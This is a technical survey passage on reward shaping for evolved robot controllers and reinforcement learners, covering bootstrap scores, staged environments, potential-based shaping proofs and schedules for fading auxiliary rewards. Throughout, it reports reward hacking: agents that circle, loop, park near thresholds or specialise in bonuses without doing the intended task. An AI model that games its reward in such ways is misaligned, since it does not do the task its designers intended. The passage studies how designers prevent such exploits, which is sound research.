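Schuster and Harman, in *Incremental Evolution of Complex Light Switching Behavior*, used a sum with a fixed weight. Their simulated robot lived in a walled box with one or two light switches, which were square tiles that turned a light on or off when the robot drove onto them. At each time step the robot earned

(1 if not stalled, otherwise 0) × (speed + 2 × light sensed).

The task here is to turn on the light, and speed is an auxiliary reward to encourage exploring. Driving in large circles in the dark earned an estimated 30 points over a whole run, while a robot that found a switch within three seconds and then circled with the light on earned about 375. With one switch in the middle of the box, the population average levelled off at about 175 by generation 30, mainly because many robots took longer than three seconds to find the switch.

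Even the small speed term affected the finished behaviour. In some runs the robots stayed on the switch and wiggled, which kept the light on but lost them points for speed. In others they circled the switch and occasionally clipped a corner of it, turning the light off. Schuster and Harman found two faults in earlier versions of the fitness score only by watching the robots. A term for keeping away from walls had held back exploration, and a version without the stall factor had let robots score well by switching on the light and then driving into a wall.

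A designer can avoid setting a weight by giving partial credit and success separate ranges. For the room with obstacles, Duarte and colleagues scored each trial as follows:

- Robot leaves the room: 5 + the unused fraction of the allotted time
- Robot stays inside: (D − closest distance to the exit) / D

Here D is the distance from the middle of the room to the exit. A successful trial earns between 5 and 6 points and a failure at most 1, so within a single trial, reaching the exit always scores more than only getting close to it.

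This ordering may not hold when scores are averaged over fifty trials. A robot that always stops just short of the exit averages nearly 1. A robot that leaves in a fraction *q* of trials, and makes no progress in the others, averages between 5*q* and 6*q*, so it scores higher only when *q* exceeds roughly 17 to 20%. Raising the bonus from 5 to 50 would lower that threshold to about 2%, but a lucky exit would then greatly inflate a robot's average.

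### A score that disappears with the first win

Nelson and colleagues went further and discarded the auxiliary score of any controller that had won a game. Each controller played two games per generation against one randomly chosen opponent. Its fitness was

- 3 points for two wins, 1 for a win and a draw, or 0.5 for a win and a loss
- −α(D − d) − s − m if it won neither game

In the second line, *d* is the distance covered by the best robot on the team, and D is half the longest dimension of the arena. Once *d* reaches D, the distance penalty is zero, so driving further does not improve the score. The constant α sets the scale, *s* is a penalty for getting stuck, and *m* is a penalty for sending the motors commands beyond their range.

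The second line is never positive and a win always scores above zero, so any controller with a win outranks every controller without one, and the designer has no weight to balance. The designer also does not have to decide when to remove the reward. The better half of each population produced offspring that replaced the other half, so the distance score stopped affecting which controllers survived as soon as half of them had won something. If the population later lost its skill, the distance score would automatically affect survival again.

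The designer does have to supply a precondition for winning that is easy to measure. Covering half the length of the arena does not involve flags, but a robot that never leaves its corner cannot win. The scheme also needs wins to be reasonably reliable signs of skill. With only two games per generation, a controller that wins one by luck outranks a better one that happened to win none.

Nelson and colleagues evolved large neural networks in this way, with 150 or more inputs from processed video. The best controller from each of four populations then played 240 games against a hand-written program, and two of the four won a modest majority of their games. Every population had evolved with the distance score, so the experiment shows that robots can succeed when evolved with a self-removing reward, but not whether these robots needed one.

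### Starting in an easier world

A designer can also make the world easier at first, with little change to the fitness function. In the gantry experiments, Harvey and colleagues changed both the target and the score. With the wide strip, the score for a trial was E₁ = ΣYᵢ, the sum of the robot's measured distances from the opposite wall. With the small target, it was E₂ = −Σdᵢ, where dᵢ is the distance from the centre of the target at the *i*-th measurement. A robot can get full marks on E₁ anywhere along the wall with the strip, so rough steering is enough, but it has to aim to do well on E₂.

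In a comparison of one staged run with one direct run, the staged run took slightly longer but produced a more adaptable controller. Harvey and colleagues pushed a white cylinder around the arena to test a controller that had evolved on the small fixed target, and the controller followed it. They used the moving target only as a test, although later papers, including those by Duarte and colleagues and by Schuster and Harman, describe it as a third stage of evolution. The controller turned until something white entered one of its visual fields, then drove straight ahead for as long as the object stayed there, a rule that works just as well when the object moves. Other controllers from the same work relied on incidental features of the room and chased spots of reflected light on the walls.

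In 1997, Gomez and Miikkulainen evolved controllers to capture moving prey. According to Duarte and colleagues, evolution began with stationary prey, and the experimenters then raised the prey's speed step by step. The resulting controllers were more efficient and more general than controllers evolved without stages, and the easy start helped evolution begin to make progress. Speed is a convenient way to adjust difficulty because the designer can raise it in steps as small as necessary, and much of what works against slow prey also works against slightly faster prey.

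Other tasks have shown no such gain. Duarte and colleagues report that Christensen and Dorigo tested two kinds of staging on a group of physically connected robots that had to move towards a light while avoiding holes. Neither training on the parts of the task in sequence nor making the environment gradually harder brought any benefit over direct evolution. Duarte and colleagues call the task highly integrated. If moving towards the light and avoiding holes require the robots to coordinate their movements in different ways, practice on one part may not help much with the whole task.

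Staging can also be redundant. Nelson and colleagues evolved some of their populations through seven increasingly difficult mazes, moving each population on when it won enough games. The others spent the whole run in the hardest maze. Each group produced one of the two successful controllers, so the easier mazes gave no clear advantage. They think the distance score had already solved the problem of starting in the hard maze. Two populations per group are too few to settle this, but two remedies for a flat score are unlikely to help twice as much as one.

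Schuster and Harman found that robots did clearly better with the light switch in a corner of the box if they had first evolved with it in the middle. Robots evolved from scratch with the switch in the corner wandered mostly aimlessly and averaged about 100 points after 100 generations. The pre-evolved robots reached about 250, mostly by following the walls until they hit the switch. Before moving the switch, Schuster and Harman filled the population of 20 with four copies of each of the best four controllers and four random newcomers, to keep it diverse enough to adapt.

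The staged robots evolved for 200 generations in all and the others for 100, and the others' scores were still rising slowly at the end. But the staged robots made most of their improvement in the corner world within their first five generations there, after about 105 in total, so the extra time can explain only a small part of the difference. With two switches near the middle, robots evolved from scratch did fairly well, averaging about 325 points. Schuster and Harman conclude that an easier stage sometimes helps, and that it is not always obvious which one will.

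### A first stage that makes things worse

Fukunaga's *Application of an Incremental Evolution Technique to Spacecraft Design Optimization* compared good and bad first stages on equal terms. The task was to design a probe that would drop onto Mars and bury itself in the soil. Only the probe's length and diameter evolved, and its score was its penetration depth divided by its length. A design that bounced off scored zero, and an impossible design scored below zero.

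The final test used moderately hard soil, with a soil number of 7 (higher numbers mean softer soil). Fukunaga ran each population for 100 generations. For the first 30, he used a different soil, from very hard (3) to very soft (14), and he ran each version 30 times. Starting in soft soil gave significantly better probes than using the final soil throughout, while starting in very hard soil gave significantly worse ones.

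Because the design had only two variables, Fukunaga could sample scores across the whole range of designs. The best design was in about the same place for every soil. In soft soil, every physically possible probe penetrated, so the scores formed a fairly smooth surface. In very hard soil, workable designs were scattered among ones that bounced off, and evolution could easily get stuck. He suggests that a useful first stage has its best solutions in the same region as the final task and is easier to search. The hard soil met only the first of these conditions.

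His results are about probe designs. A controller's score depends on far more than two numbers, so nobody can inspect it this way. A designer can still test the first condition with little effort by taking controllers from different points in the easy stage and scoring them on the final task. If controllers that score better on the easy task don't also score better on the final one, the easy stage is training the wrong behaviour. The gantry group's best controller on the wide strip, which did badly on the small target, is a mild example.

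### Keeping the scores apart

Some methods compare controllers on the task score and the auxiliary score separately instead of adding the two. One controller dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and strictly better on at least one. Selection favours controllers that no other controller dominates. In the earlier example, one controller scores 0 on the task and 5 on the auxiliary behaviour, and the other scores 3 and 1. Neither dominates the other, so both can breed, and a descendant of either may combine their strengths.

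Mouret and Doncieux treated the intermediate goals of a light-seeking robot as separate objectives in *Incremental Evolution of Animats' Behaviors as a Multi-objective Optimization* (2008). The designer still has to name the goals but doesn't have to rank them, weight them or decide when to move from one to the next. If robots can solve the task in several ways, different parts of the population can follow different ones.

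Selection weakens as objectives are added. If 100 controllers had random, unrelated scores, about 5 would be undominated with two objectives, 14 with three and 44 with five. Those 44 would count as equally good, including any that excel at one minor step and can do nothing else. Related objectives weaken selection less, but the method still suits a few intermediate goals better than a long list.

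### Rewarding difference instead of progress

All these methods assume that the designer knows a useful intermediate step. In *Overcoming the Bootstrap Problem in Evolutionary Robotics Using Behavioral Diversity* (2009), Mouret and Doncieux tested an alternative that doesn't require this. They kept the task score as one objective and added a second, the average distance between a controller's behaviour and the behaviour of the rest of the population. On a light-seeking robot, this gave similar results to rewarding intermediate goals.

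In the invented light task from the previous section, for example, each controller can be described by the share of trials in which it goes to the light. In a population of ignorers, which all have a share of about 0.5, the most unusual controllers are the approacher (1) and the avoider (0). All three types score 0.5 on the task, so the diversity objective determines which breed, and it promotes both approachers and avoiders. Both are useful because a learner can evolve from either by adding a reversal rule. A bias towards the light would have promoted only the approachers, an arbitrary choice based on which behaviour the designer thought of first.

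The results with digital organisms are also some reason to be cautious about specifying which intermediate steps to reward. EQU evolved by many routes, no single intermediate was essential, and some routes passed through harmful mutations that no designer would have rewarded. But EQU never evolved when it was the only function rewarded. The experiment did not include a reward for diversity, so it can't show whether such a reward would have replaced the rewards for the eight simpler functions.

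As with novelty search, the result depends on which features of behaviour the designer compares. If the designer of the light task described controllers by their average speed, controllers that approach the light would not stand out, and the score would remain flat in practice. The larger the range of possible behaviours, the more of the search goes to controllers that are different but useless. This method works well when the designer knows which features of behaviour matter but not which values are best.

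| Construction | What the designer has to know | When the extra reward stops affecting selection |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | A useful step, and its value relative to the task | When the designer sets the weight to zero |
| Bootstrap score | A measurable precondition for any success | When enough controllers succeed |
| Easier world | A scale of difficulty on which skill carries over | When the world reaches full difficulty |
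| Separate objectives | A few useful steps, without their order or value | When the designer drops the extra objectives |
| Diversity | Which features of behaviour matter | When the designer drops the diversity objective |

Where a clear precondition exists, the bootstrap score requires the least judgement, because success removes the reward. The evidence is too weak to rank the five in general, because most of the robot experiments had one to ten runs per condition and no experiment here compares all five on one task.

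*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger system that uses versions of these ideas. The system, from Google DeepMind, evolves computer programs and uses language models to write the variations. It can test a new program on easy cases first and move on to harder ones only if the program does well. It also accepts several scores at once, and the team found that pursuing several often improved the result on the one score they cared about. They suggest, much as in the argument for diversity, that programs that excel by different measures tend to work differently and so give the language model more varied material to build on.

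Yu and colleagues (2025) dealt with flat scores in *DAPO*, a reinforcement learning method for training language models on mathematical problems. The model generates several answers to each problem, and training favours those that score above the group's average. If the answers are all wrong or all right, they score the same and the model learns nothing from the problem. DAPO leaves out such problems and draws others until every problem in the batch has both right and wrong answers. This automatically selects problems of suitable difficulty, much as the sequence of mazes did for Nelson's robots, and needs no reward for partial answers. It works only while the model solves some problems some of the time. If the model fails at all of them, the designer has to find easier problems or reward an intermediate step.

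## How extra rewards are exploited, and when they leave the goal unchanged

An auxiliary reward raises a controller's score for an intermediate behaviour, whether or not the controller goes on to complete the task. If repeating that behaviour is easier than completing the task, the controller can score well by repeating it and never finishing.

In the best-known example, from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a reinforcement learner to balance a simulated bicycle and then to ride it to a goal. They rewarded the learner for getting closer to the goal but did not punish it for moving away. It learned to ride in circles, earning reward on the half of each circle that approached the goal and losing none on the half that moved away, so it could earn the same reward again on every lap.

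### The arithmetic of a loop

Suppose a robot starts five steps from a goal. It earns 1 point for each step towards the goal, nothing for a step away, and 10 points for arriving, which ends the trial. Going straight there earns 15 points. If the robot instead takes two steps forward and two steps back, it earns 2 points and ends up where it began. Repeating this loop 20 times takes 80 steps and earns 40 points.

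If trials last 80 steps, a robot can score even higher by looping 18 times and then going to the goal, earning 36 + 15 = 51 points. A designer who checked only whether the robot arrived would miss this exploit.

Raising the value of the goal to 50 points would make going straight there better than looping for 80 steps, but not for 200. Discounting future rewards limits the value of a loop however long the trial lasts. With a discount of γ = 0.9 per step, looping forever is worth

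(1 + 0.9) / (1 − 0.9⁴) = 5.5 points,

and going straight to the goal is worth 10.7. At γ = 0.99, however, looping is worth 50.5 points and going straight only 14.5. A heavy discount also makes distant goals nearly worthless. At γ = 0.9, arriving at a 10-point goal on the fiftieth step adds only about 0.06 points.

Subtracting a point for each step away from the goal is a better repair, because every loop then earns exactly zero (without discounting).

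Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, with a bonus for approaching the goal and no deduction for retreating. The agent had to cross a small grid through the single opening in a wall or a strip of lava, and earned up to 1 point for reaching the goal. They calculated that stepping back and forth between two neighbouring cells would earn about 2 points in bonuses after discounting, which is comparable to the value of reaching the goal. None of the 20 agents trained with this bonus learned the task.

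Designers can create loops even when they don't intend to reward progress. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions*, an agent in a racing game goes in circles instead of finishing the race.

### Repairing the score and getting another shortcut

Evolved controllers exploit scores too, and fixing one fault often exposes another. In *Sooner than Expected*, Schmickl, Zahadat and Hamann (2016) repeatedly changed their fitness function for a task that a few lines of code can solve. An agent moves along a row of cells whose "quality" rises from about −1 at one end to about +1 at the other. It senses the quality of the cell on each side. The agent must climb to an upper threshold, descend to a lower one, and repeat.

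They evolved populations of 150 controllers for 300 generations, with 30 runs per setting. They tried two types of 11-neuron network: a simple recurrent network and a network of leaky integrators like those in the landmark experiments.

| Fitness function | What the best controllers did |
|---|---|
| 1 point per correct switch, quality always rising in the same direction | Followed a memorised path, which failed when the direction was reversed |
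| The same, but taking the lower score from two opposite directions | Still did not respond to the gradient as intended |
| Quality of the current cell, added up over all steps, with the sign reversed during descent | Stopped just short of the threshold and stayed there |
| 100 points per switch, plus 0.01 × the quality of the final cell (sign reversed during descent) | Zigzagged blindly (leaky integrators), or switched once and never switched back (simple networks) |
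| 100 points per switch, plus 0.01 × the sum over all steps | Much the same |
| The same, with trials of 56 steps instead of 250 | Zigzagged quickly and blindly (leaky integrators); did no better with simple networks |

Schmickl and colleagues introduced the sum over all steps to reward each move in the right direction, including early moves that never reached a threshold. However, the reward changes sign when a climbing agent crosses the upper threshold and switches to descending, so the agent now loses almost the maximum on a cell where it had been earning that much. If the two thresholds are equally far from the middle, a complete climb or descent earns about zero, because losses in one half cancel gains in the other. But in an invented example, an agent that stays on a cell of quality 0.75, just below a threshold of 0.8, earns 150 points in 200 steps. In the actual experiment, both types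 of network scored higher than a hand-written controller that did the task perfectly.

In the next two fitness functions, the position rewards in a 250-step trial could total at most about 2.5 points, while a single switch earned 100. Parking was therefore no longer worthwhile, but the intended behaviour still did not evolve. Agents that zigzagged blindly earned the task reward, because sweeping back and forth crosses both thresholds whether or not the agent responds to the gradient. Schmickl and colleagues revealed this by testing controllers in a world where quality was highest in the middle. Some did reasonably well when they started from one end, but none did so from both ends.

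Schmickl and colleagues' networks were capable of the task. When evolution started from hand-set weights that already worked fairly well, it produced optimal behaviour. They conclude that evolution from scratch will fail on this task unless the method encourages separate modules or protects functions that have already evolved. This is a broad claim to base on two network types and one simple evolutionary algorithm. Tuci and colleagues had already evolved similar switching without designed modules, though with an elaborate fitness function.

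Penalising retreat does not remove every shortcut either. In *Evolution of Sustained Foraging in 3D Environments With Physics*, Chaumont and Adami (2011) evolved the bodies and controllers of simulated creatures that had to reach pieces of food. At each time step, they multiplied a creature's score by 1 plus the distance in metres by which it had approached the food, so moving away gave a factor below 1. A creature that moved 0.1 m towards the food and 0.1 m back had its score multiplied by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so repeating this loop gradually lowered its score.

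Under this score the best creatures hardly moved. Chaumont and Adami added a reward for distance travelled in any direction, and the creatures quickly evolved to move fast but steered badly, apparently because a faster gait is easier to evolve than better steering. They then capped the travel reward at one metre. Steadily approaching distant food could still earn more than reaching food nearby, so they added a bonus for each piece reached. Creatures then specialised in whichever direction had led them to their first piece, so Chaumont and Adami halved the approach reward after each piece.

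Some creatures covered ground by falling over. Chaumont and Adami tried to prevent this by activating and deactivating each creature several times before its trial began. Other creatures jumped violently and sometimes landed near food by luck. Because of such cases, a very high score early in evolution usually indicated a bad strategy. Chaumont and Adami inspected the evolved creatures by eye before choosing one to start the next stage.

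A score can also reward the wrong behaviour because of how the designer measures the task. Wales, Wells and Meeden, in *Nature versus Nurture in Evolutionary Computation*, scored simulated robots by how much of a labyrinth they covered, counting the grid squares each robot entered. The squares were half as wide as the robot. Many robots wove from side to side along the corridors to enter as many squares as possible, and some clung to the walls and moved too slowly to finish.

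### A bonus that cancels out

Potential-based shaping avoids these exploits in reinforcement learning. The designer attaches a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state s. It can express how close the agent seems to be to the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that the designer can then add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for every step from s to s′ without changing the best policy. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and γ must be the discount the learner itself uses.

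With γ = 1, the agent gains when the potential rises and loses the same amount when it falls, so a closed loop earns no net bonus. With a bonus of this form, the bicycle would have gained nothing by riding in circles. Ng and colleagues traced several known failures of reward shaping to rewards that do not have this form.

The proof adds up the bonuses over a whole attempt. For a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted sum is

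[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The same happens to every later state except the last. After T steps, what remains is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

This is a telescoping sum. If the designer sets the potential to zero in every state where an attempt can end, the first term disappears and the total bonus is −Φ(s₀). This depends only on the starting state, so every policy's expected total shifts by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. The argument applies from any starting state, so the best action in each state also stays the same. If an attempt never ends, the first term still shrinks to zero, provided that γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded.

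A corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4, gives a numerical example of the cancellation. The agent starts in cell 1. It receives 9 points for reaching cell 0 or 10 for reaching cell 4, and either ends the attempt. The discount factor is 0.9. The designer assumes that the agent should go for the larger reward, so gives cells 1 to 3 potentials equal to their numbers and both end cells a potential of zero.

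On the direct route to the right, the agent receives these bonuses:

- from cell 1 to cell 2: 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8
- from cell 2 to cell 3: 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7
- from cell 3 to cell 4: 0.9 × 0 − 3 = −3

The discounted sum is 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.81 × 3 = −1. Going left takes one step and brings a bonus of 0.9 × 0 − 1, which is also −1. The last column of the table shows what happens if the designer forgets to change the potential of cell 4 from 4 to zero.

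| Route | Task reward, discounted | Total with bonus | Total if cell 4 keeps its potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, one step | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Right, three steps | 8.1 | 7.1 | 10.0 |
| Right, with one step back on the way | 6.6 | 5.6 | 7.9 |

The designer was wrong about the corridor, because the smaller reward on the left is closer and so is worth more after discounting. This mistake does no lasting harm if the bonus is built correctly, since the bonus then lowers all three totals by 1 and going left remains best. But if the potential of cell 4 is left at 4, the direct route to the right gains 0.9³ × 4 ≈ 2.9 points and becomes the best route. This is why the potential has to be zero wherever an attempt can end.

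A one-off reward for reaching a milestone also prevents loops, because the agent can collect it only once. The reward can still change the best route, as *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out. If the first visit to cell 3 in the corridor earned 2 points, the right-hand route would be worth 8.1 + 0.9 × 2 = 9.9 points, more than the 9 points for the left-hand route.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that if the designer knows nothing more about the task, an added reward of any other form may make a worse policy optimal. A designer who knows more has more freedom, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies in a given task.

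### What a step-by-step learner gains

A bonus with a fixed total can still help a learner that updates its estimates after every step. In the corridor, a learner whose estimates all start at zero receives 0.8 points the first time it steps right from cell 1, before it has ever reached an end. Without the bonus, that step would not have changed its estimates.

Many learners keep a Q-value, an estimate of future reward, for each action in each state. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner that starts with Q-values based on the potential makes the same updates as one that receives the bonus. The bonus therefore works like a starting guess that experience corrects, so the designer does not need to remove the bonus to restore the original goal.

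A poor guess may take a long time to correct. The corridor learner first learned to go right, which is the wrong direction, and it has to reach the left end to find that out. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), which proposes using a language model's judgements in the potential, emphasises that the theorem covers which policies are best, not how fast the agent learns. A bad potential can slow learning to any extent by sending the agent away from useful parts of the world.

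Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this in the grid with lava, in a preregistered experiment with two potentials and ten training runs per condition. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, which ignores obstacles, and the other used the length of the shortest open path. The agent learned faster with the path-based potential than with no bonus, but the straight-line potential produced no detectable gain.

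The straight-line potential also more than doubled deaths in lava early in training. Khabibullaev and Dandekar had predicted an increase because the potential must be zero wherever an attempt ends. Their potentials rose from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, and lava also had a potential of 0 because it ended the attempt. An agent halfway to the goal therefore received about +0.5 for stepping into lava and at most about +0.12 for an ordinary step forward. Over the whole attempt, an agent that died received the same discounted bonus as one that reached the goal, and it missed the task reward, so dying was never the best policy. But an agent could not learn this before it had found the goal.

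In the version without lava, when the agent could see only a small area around it, some runs with the path-based potential still got stuck in loops and never learned the task. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that a side effect of discounting caused the loops. With a negative potential, an agent that stays where it is receives a small positive bonus at every step, because γΦ(s) − Φ(s) is positive when Φ(s) is below zero. They raised the potential by a constant so that standing still brought a penalty instead, but the loops remained, so the side effect cannot be the whole explanation.

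They cite two other results in which the guarantee holds but the speed of learning changes. In 2025, Müller and Kudenko found that adding a constant to the potential leaves the best policy unchanged but affects learning. In the same year, Adamczyk and colleagues used the learner's own estimates of future reward as the potential. This improved learning in some environments and worsened it in others.

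The second method changes the potential during training. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the guarantee can still hold when the potential changes, and *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on their result to keep improving a potential throughout training. The sum cancels only if the agent loses the same value on leaving a state that it gained on entering it. If the designer raises a cell's potential from 2 to 5 while the agent is in it, deducting 5 on exit would leave the agent 3 points short.

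This is harder for the many current learners that store past steps and train on them again later, because a stored bonus may have been calculated from an outdated potential. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) examines when the guarantee still holds with stored records, learned estimates and rescaled rewards. The review leaves open how fast a potential can change without making the learner unstable.

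Other recent work uses differences in potential without claiming the full guarantee. *PGPO* (2026) trains agents on multi-turn tasks, where a single result at the end does not show which turns helped. It estimates the potential of each state from statistics on groups of attempts, then judges each turn by the change in potential. The theorem inspired this method, but the theorem's classical form applies to potentials fixed in advance.

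### Why the same bonus does nothing for selection

In the standard evolutionary cycle, selection depends only on each controller's total reward. Suppose the designer adds a potential-based bonus to each step, calculates the total with the same discount as the bonus, starts every controller in the same state and sets the potential to zero at the end of the trial. Every controller's total then changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so a designer who breeds from the top half of the population, or from the winners of small tournaments, will choose the same parents as before.

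A potential based on closeness to the stick would therefore not solve the bootstrap problem for the stick-removing robot. A robot that reaches the stick collects bonuses along the way but loses them at the end of the trial. It finishes with the same total as a robot that spins on the spot, so the fitness landscape stays flat.

If offspring numbers are proportional to scores, adding a constant to every score does affect selection, but only by weakening it. A controller with 3 points leaves three times as many offspring as one with 1 point. If both gain 10 points, it leaves only about 1.2 times as many.

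The cancellation also depends on where the trials start. If each controller starts from its own random position, −Φ(s₀) differs between controllers, which adds random differences to their scores. Testing every controller from the same set of starting positions avoids this.

Designers of robot experiments often add up scores without discounting, and a bonus with γ below 1 then no longer cancels. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid, γ is 0.99 and an attempt can last 324 steps. By their formula, an agent that never leaves the start collects an undiscounted total of 3.24 bonus points, while one that reaches the goal in 20 steps collects about 1.1, plus 0.94 for the task. Using these totals as fitness would favour the agent that stands still. Setting γ to 1 in the bonus removes this fault because the undiscounted sum becomes Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

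The term Φ(s_T) can help selection if the designer does not set it to zero at the end of the trial, because it then scores controllers by how close they finish to the goal. This can separate controllers that all score zero on the task. Chaumont and Adami's approach score works in much the same way. When each step is short, multiplying the factors gives nearly the same result as raising *e* to the power of the total distance gained, so the route hardly matters. Ending up 10 metres closer to the food multiplies a creature's score by about 22,000.

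Such a bonus helps by changing which controllers selection favours. In the corridor, it would let selection distinguish between controllers that never reach either end, but it would also make the right-hand route score higher than the better one on the left. The same problem can arise in engineering design. *PhysEDA* (2026) adds a potential-based bonus to a method for placing electronic components. Every attempt starts from an empty layout, so the only part of the bonus that can vary depends on the finished layout. Unless that part is the same for every finished layout, the bonus favours some layouts over others.

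Evolution that selects controllers by total reward therefore cannot use a bonus that leaves every ranking unchanged. To help selection, a bonus has to change how some controllers rank under the task reward, and the designer then has to keep it from affecting which controllers are selected in the end. Nelson and colleagues did this by ignoring the distance score of any controller that had won a game. With an ordinary weighted sum, the designer has to reduce the bonus's weight to zero at some point, and an exploit that has already spread may persist after that. A step-by-step learner can keep a potential-based bonus throughout training, because it learns from the bonus at each step even though the bonus's total is fixed.

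Some reinforcement learning methods weight every action by the total reward of the whole attempt. For these methods, as for evolution, the bonus doesn't change how attempts from the same start compare, because it adds the same constant to each. Methods that count only the rewards from a given step onwards can gain a little. The bonus remaining from state s is always −Φ(s), so a good potential cancels part of the difference in expected reward between easy and hard positions, which makes actions easier to compare.

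The closest evolutionary equivalent of Wiewiora's starting guess is a well-chosen first population, such as the clones the Sussex group used to restart its search. This gives evolution a head start without adding anything to the score. Chaumont and Adami combined a head start with a change of score. They began each later stage with copies of a creature from the previous stage, and one of their fitness functions counted only the pieces of food reached.

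## Deciding when and how fast to remove the extra reward

A designer who scores controllers by T + wA, the task reward plus a weighted auxiliary reward, must decide how to reduce the weight w to zero. Four simple rules cover most of the options. In the formulas, w₀ is the starting weight and g is the number of generations or training steps so far.

- Sudden stop: w = w₀ before generation G, and 0 from then on.
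- Linear decline: w = w₀(1 − g/G) until generation G, and 0 from then on.
- Performance threshold: w = w₀ until the task score reaches a level Γ, and 0 from then on.
- Self-limiting bonus: w = w₀ × max(H − q, 0), where q is the share of attempts that show the rewarded behaviour and H is a target share.

A sudden stop and a linear decline both follow a fixed schedule, so the designer must predict how long the search will take. If w reaches zero before the later behaviour that makes the rewarded one useful has appeared, selection stops favouring the rewarded one. If the bonus lasts too long, the population may specialise in earning it, and may also lose the variety from which the later behaviour could have come. In a population of 100 that breeds at random, chance alone halves the inherited variety in about 69 generations unless mutation replaces it, and strong selection for the bonus removes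 it faster.

With a performance threshold, the designer doesn't have to predict when to end the reward, but the score must distinguish success from partial progress. The reward ends too early if Γ is too low and never ends if Γ is too high. A self-limiting bonus requires the designer to be able to recognise and count the behaviour. The bonus shrinks as the behaviour spreads, whether or not the behaviour is useful, and returns if the behaviour becomes rare again.

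A linear decline can be less gradual than it looks. Suppose the designer always breeds from the top half of the population. A controller with 0 on the task and 5 on the auxiliary behaviour ranks above one with 3 and 1 until w falls to 0.75, and below it from then on. But two controllers that tie on the task stay in the order of their auxiliary scores until w is exactly zero. If no controller can do the task yet, a slow decline changes nothing until its last generation, when it acts as a sudden stop. (Noise in the task score softens this, because it outweighs the bonus once w is small.)

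### Before and after the first learner

The light-and-target task, in which a bias raises the score of plain approachers from 0.5 to 0.75, illustrates the effects of bad timing. Suppose 100 robots reproduce in proportion to their scores. In each generation, 2% of the approachers' offspring lose the tendency to approach, and one in 5,000 gains the reversal rule that makes it a learner. While the bias lasts, selection keeps about 94 robots approaching the light, and a new learner appears about every 53 generations.

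A new learner is a single robot, and its line may die out by chance. If offspring numbers vary at random around their average, the line survives about 42% of the time with the bias and about 75% of the time without it, because the bias narrows the learner's lead over the approachers.

If the designer removes the bias as soon as approach is common, the approachers gradually disappear. On average they produce 0.94 learners before they are gone, and a quarter of those lines die out. Waiting longer makes failure less likely:

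| When the designer removes the bias | Chance that learning never takes hold |
|---|---|
| As soon as approach is common | 49% |
| 100 generations later | 22% |
| 300 generations later | 5% |

These figures ignore robots that regain the tendency by mutation. They also depend heavily on how rarely offspring gain the reversal rule. If one offspring in 500 gained it, immediate removal would fail less than once in a thousand runs. Early removal is risky mainly when the later behaviour arises slowly compared with how fast the earlier one decays.

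After the first learner appears, the bias slows the spread of learners. They take about 35 generations to grow from 1% to 99% of the population with the bias, and about 14 without it. The best time to remove the bias is therefore soon after the first learner appears, which the designer can detect with a performance threshold on the right score. If each robot lives equal numbers of both kinds of life, a threshold of 0.8 on the best robot's unbiased score would work, because only learners score that high. A threshold of 0.7 on the biased score would trigger even with no learners in the population.

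A self-limiting bonus does about as well here as keeping the bias until learning takes hold. If each robot that tends to approach receives a bonus of 0.6 − q, where q is the share of such robots, about 58 of them remain in the population. They produce fewer learners than 94 would, but each learner has a better chance because the bonus is tiny by then. Learning takes hold after about 115 generations on average, compared with about 125 under the constant bias.

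### Fading a reward during a contest

In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) reduced the extra reward linearly while training simulated humanoids and four-legged "ants" by reinforcement learning. The agents played one-on-one games, including sumo wrestling and penalty kicks. The winner gained 1,000 points and the loser usually lost 1,000. This reward is sparse because it comes only at the end of a game, and an agent that cannot yet walk almost never wins by its own efforts.

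The team therefore added a dense reward, which the agents received at every step for simple things such as moving forward, staying upright or getting closer to the ball. The reward at step t was

r_t = α s_t + (1 − α) R,

where s_t is the dense reward and R is the result of the game, which counts only at the final step. The factor α fell linearly to zero over 500 rounds of training, or 1,000 for penalty kicks. Each round used 409,600 steps of experience, so 500 rounds came to about 205 million steps, yet the decline typically took up only 10 to 15% of training.

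The formula raises one weight as it lowers the other, so the ratio between them changes unevenly. The dense reward has nine times the weight of the result at α = 0.9, equal weight at 0.5, and one ninth of the weight at 0.1.

For comparison, Bansal and colleagues trained other agents on the sum of both rewards throughout. They played the two kinds of agent against each other at various stages of training and averaged the results over 800 games each time. The agents whose dense reward had faded won clearly at sumo and in both roles at penalty kicks. Agents that kept the dense reward had often specialised in one part of it. Sumo wrestlers just stood up and moved to the centre of the ring, and kickers carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it.

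The size of the bonuses may explain the wrestlers' behaviour. A humanoid earned 5 points for every step it stayed upright. With a discount factor of 0.995, staying upright indefinitely is worth 5 / (1 − 0.995) = 1,000 points, as much as an immediate win.

Bansal and colleagues also report that the dense reward was crucial at the start, because agents could not otherwise find the sparse one, but they give no figures for agents trained without the dense reward. Their comparison is good evidence for removing the reward in these games. But they compared a linear decline only with no removal, so we learn little about whether it is better than a sudden stop.

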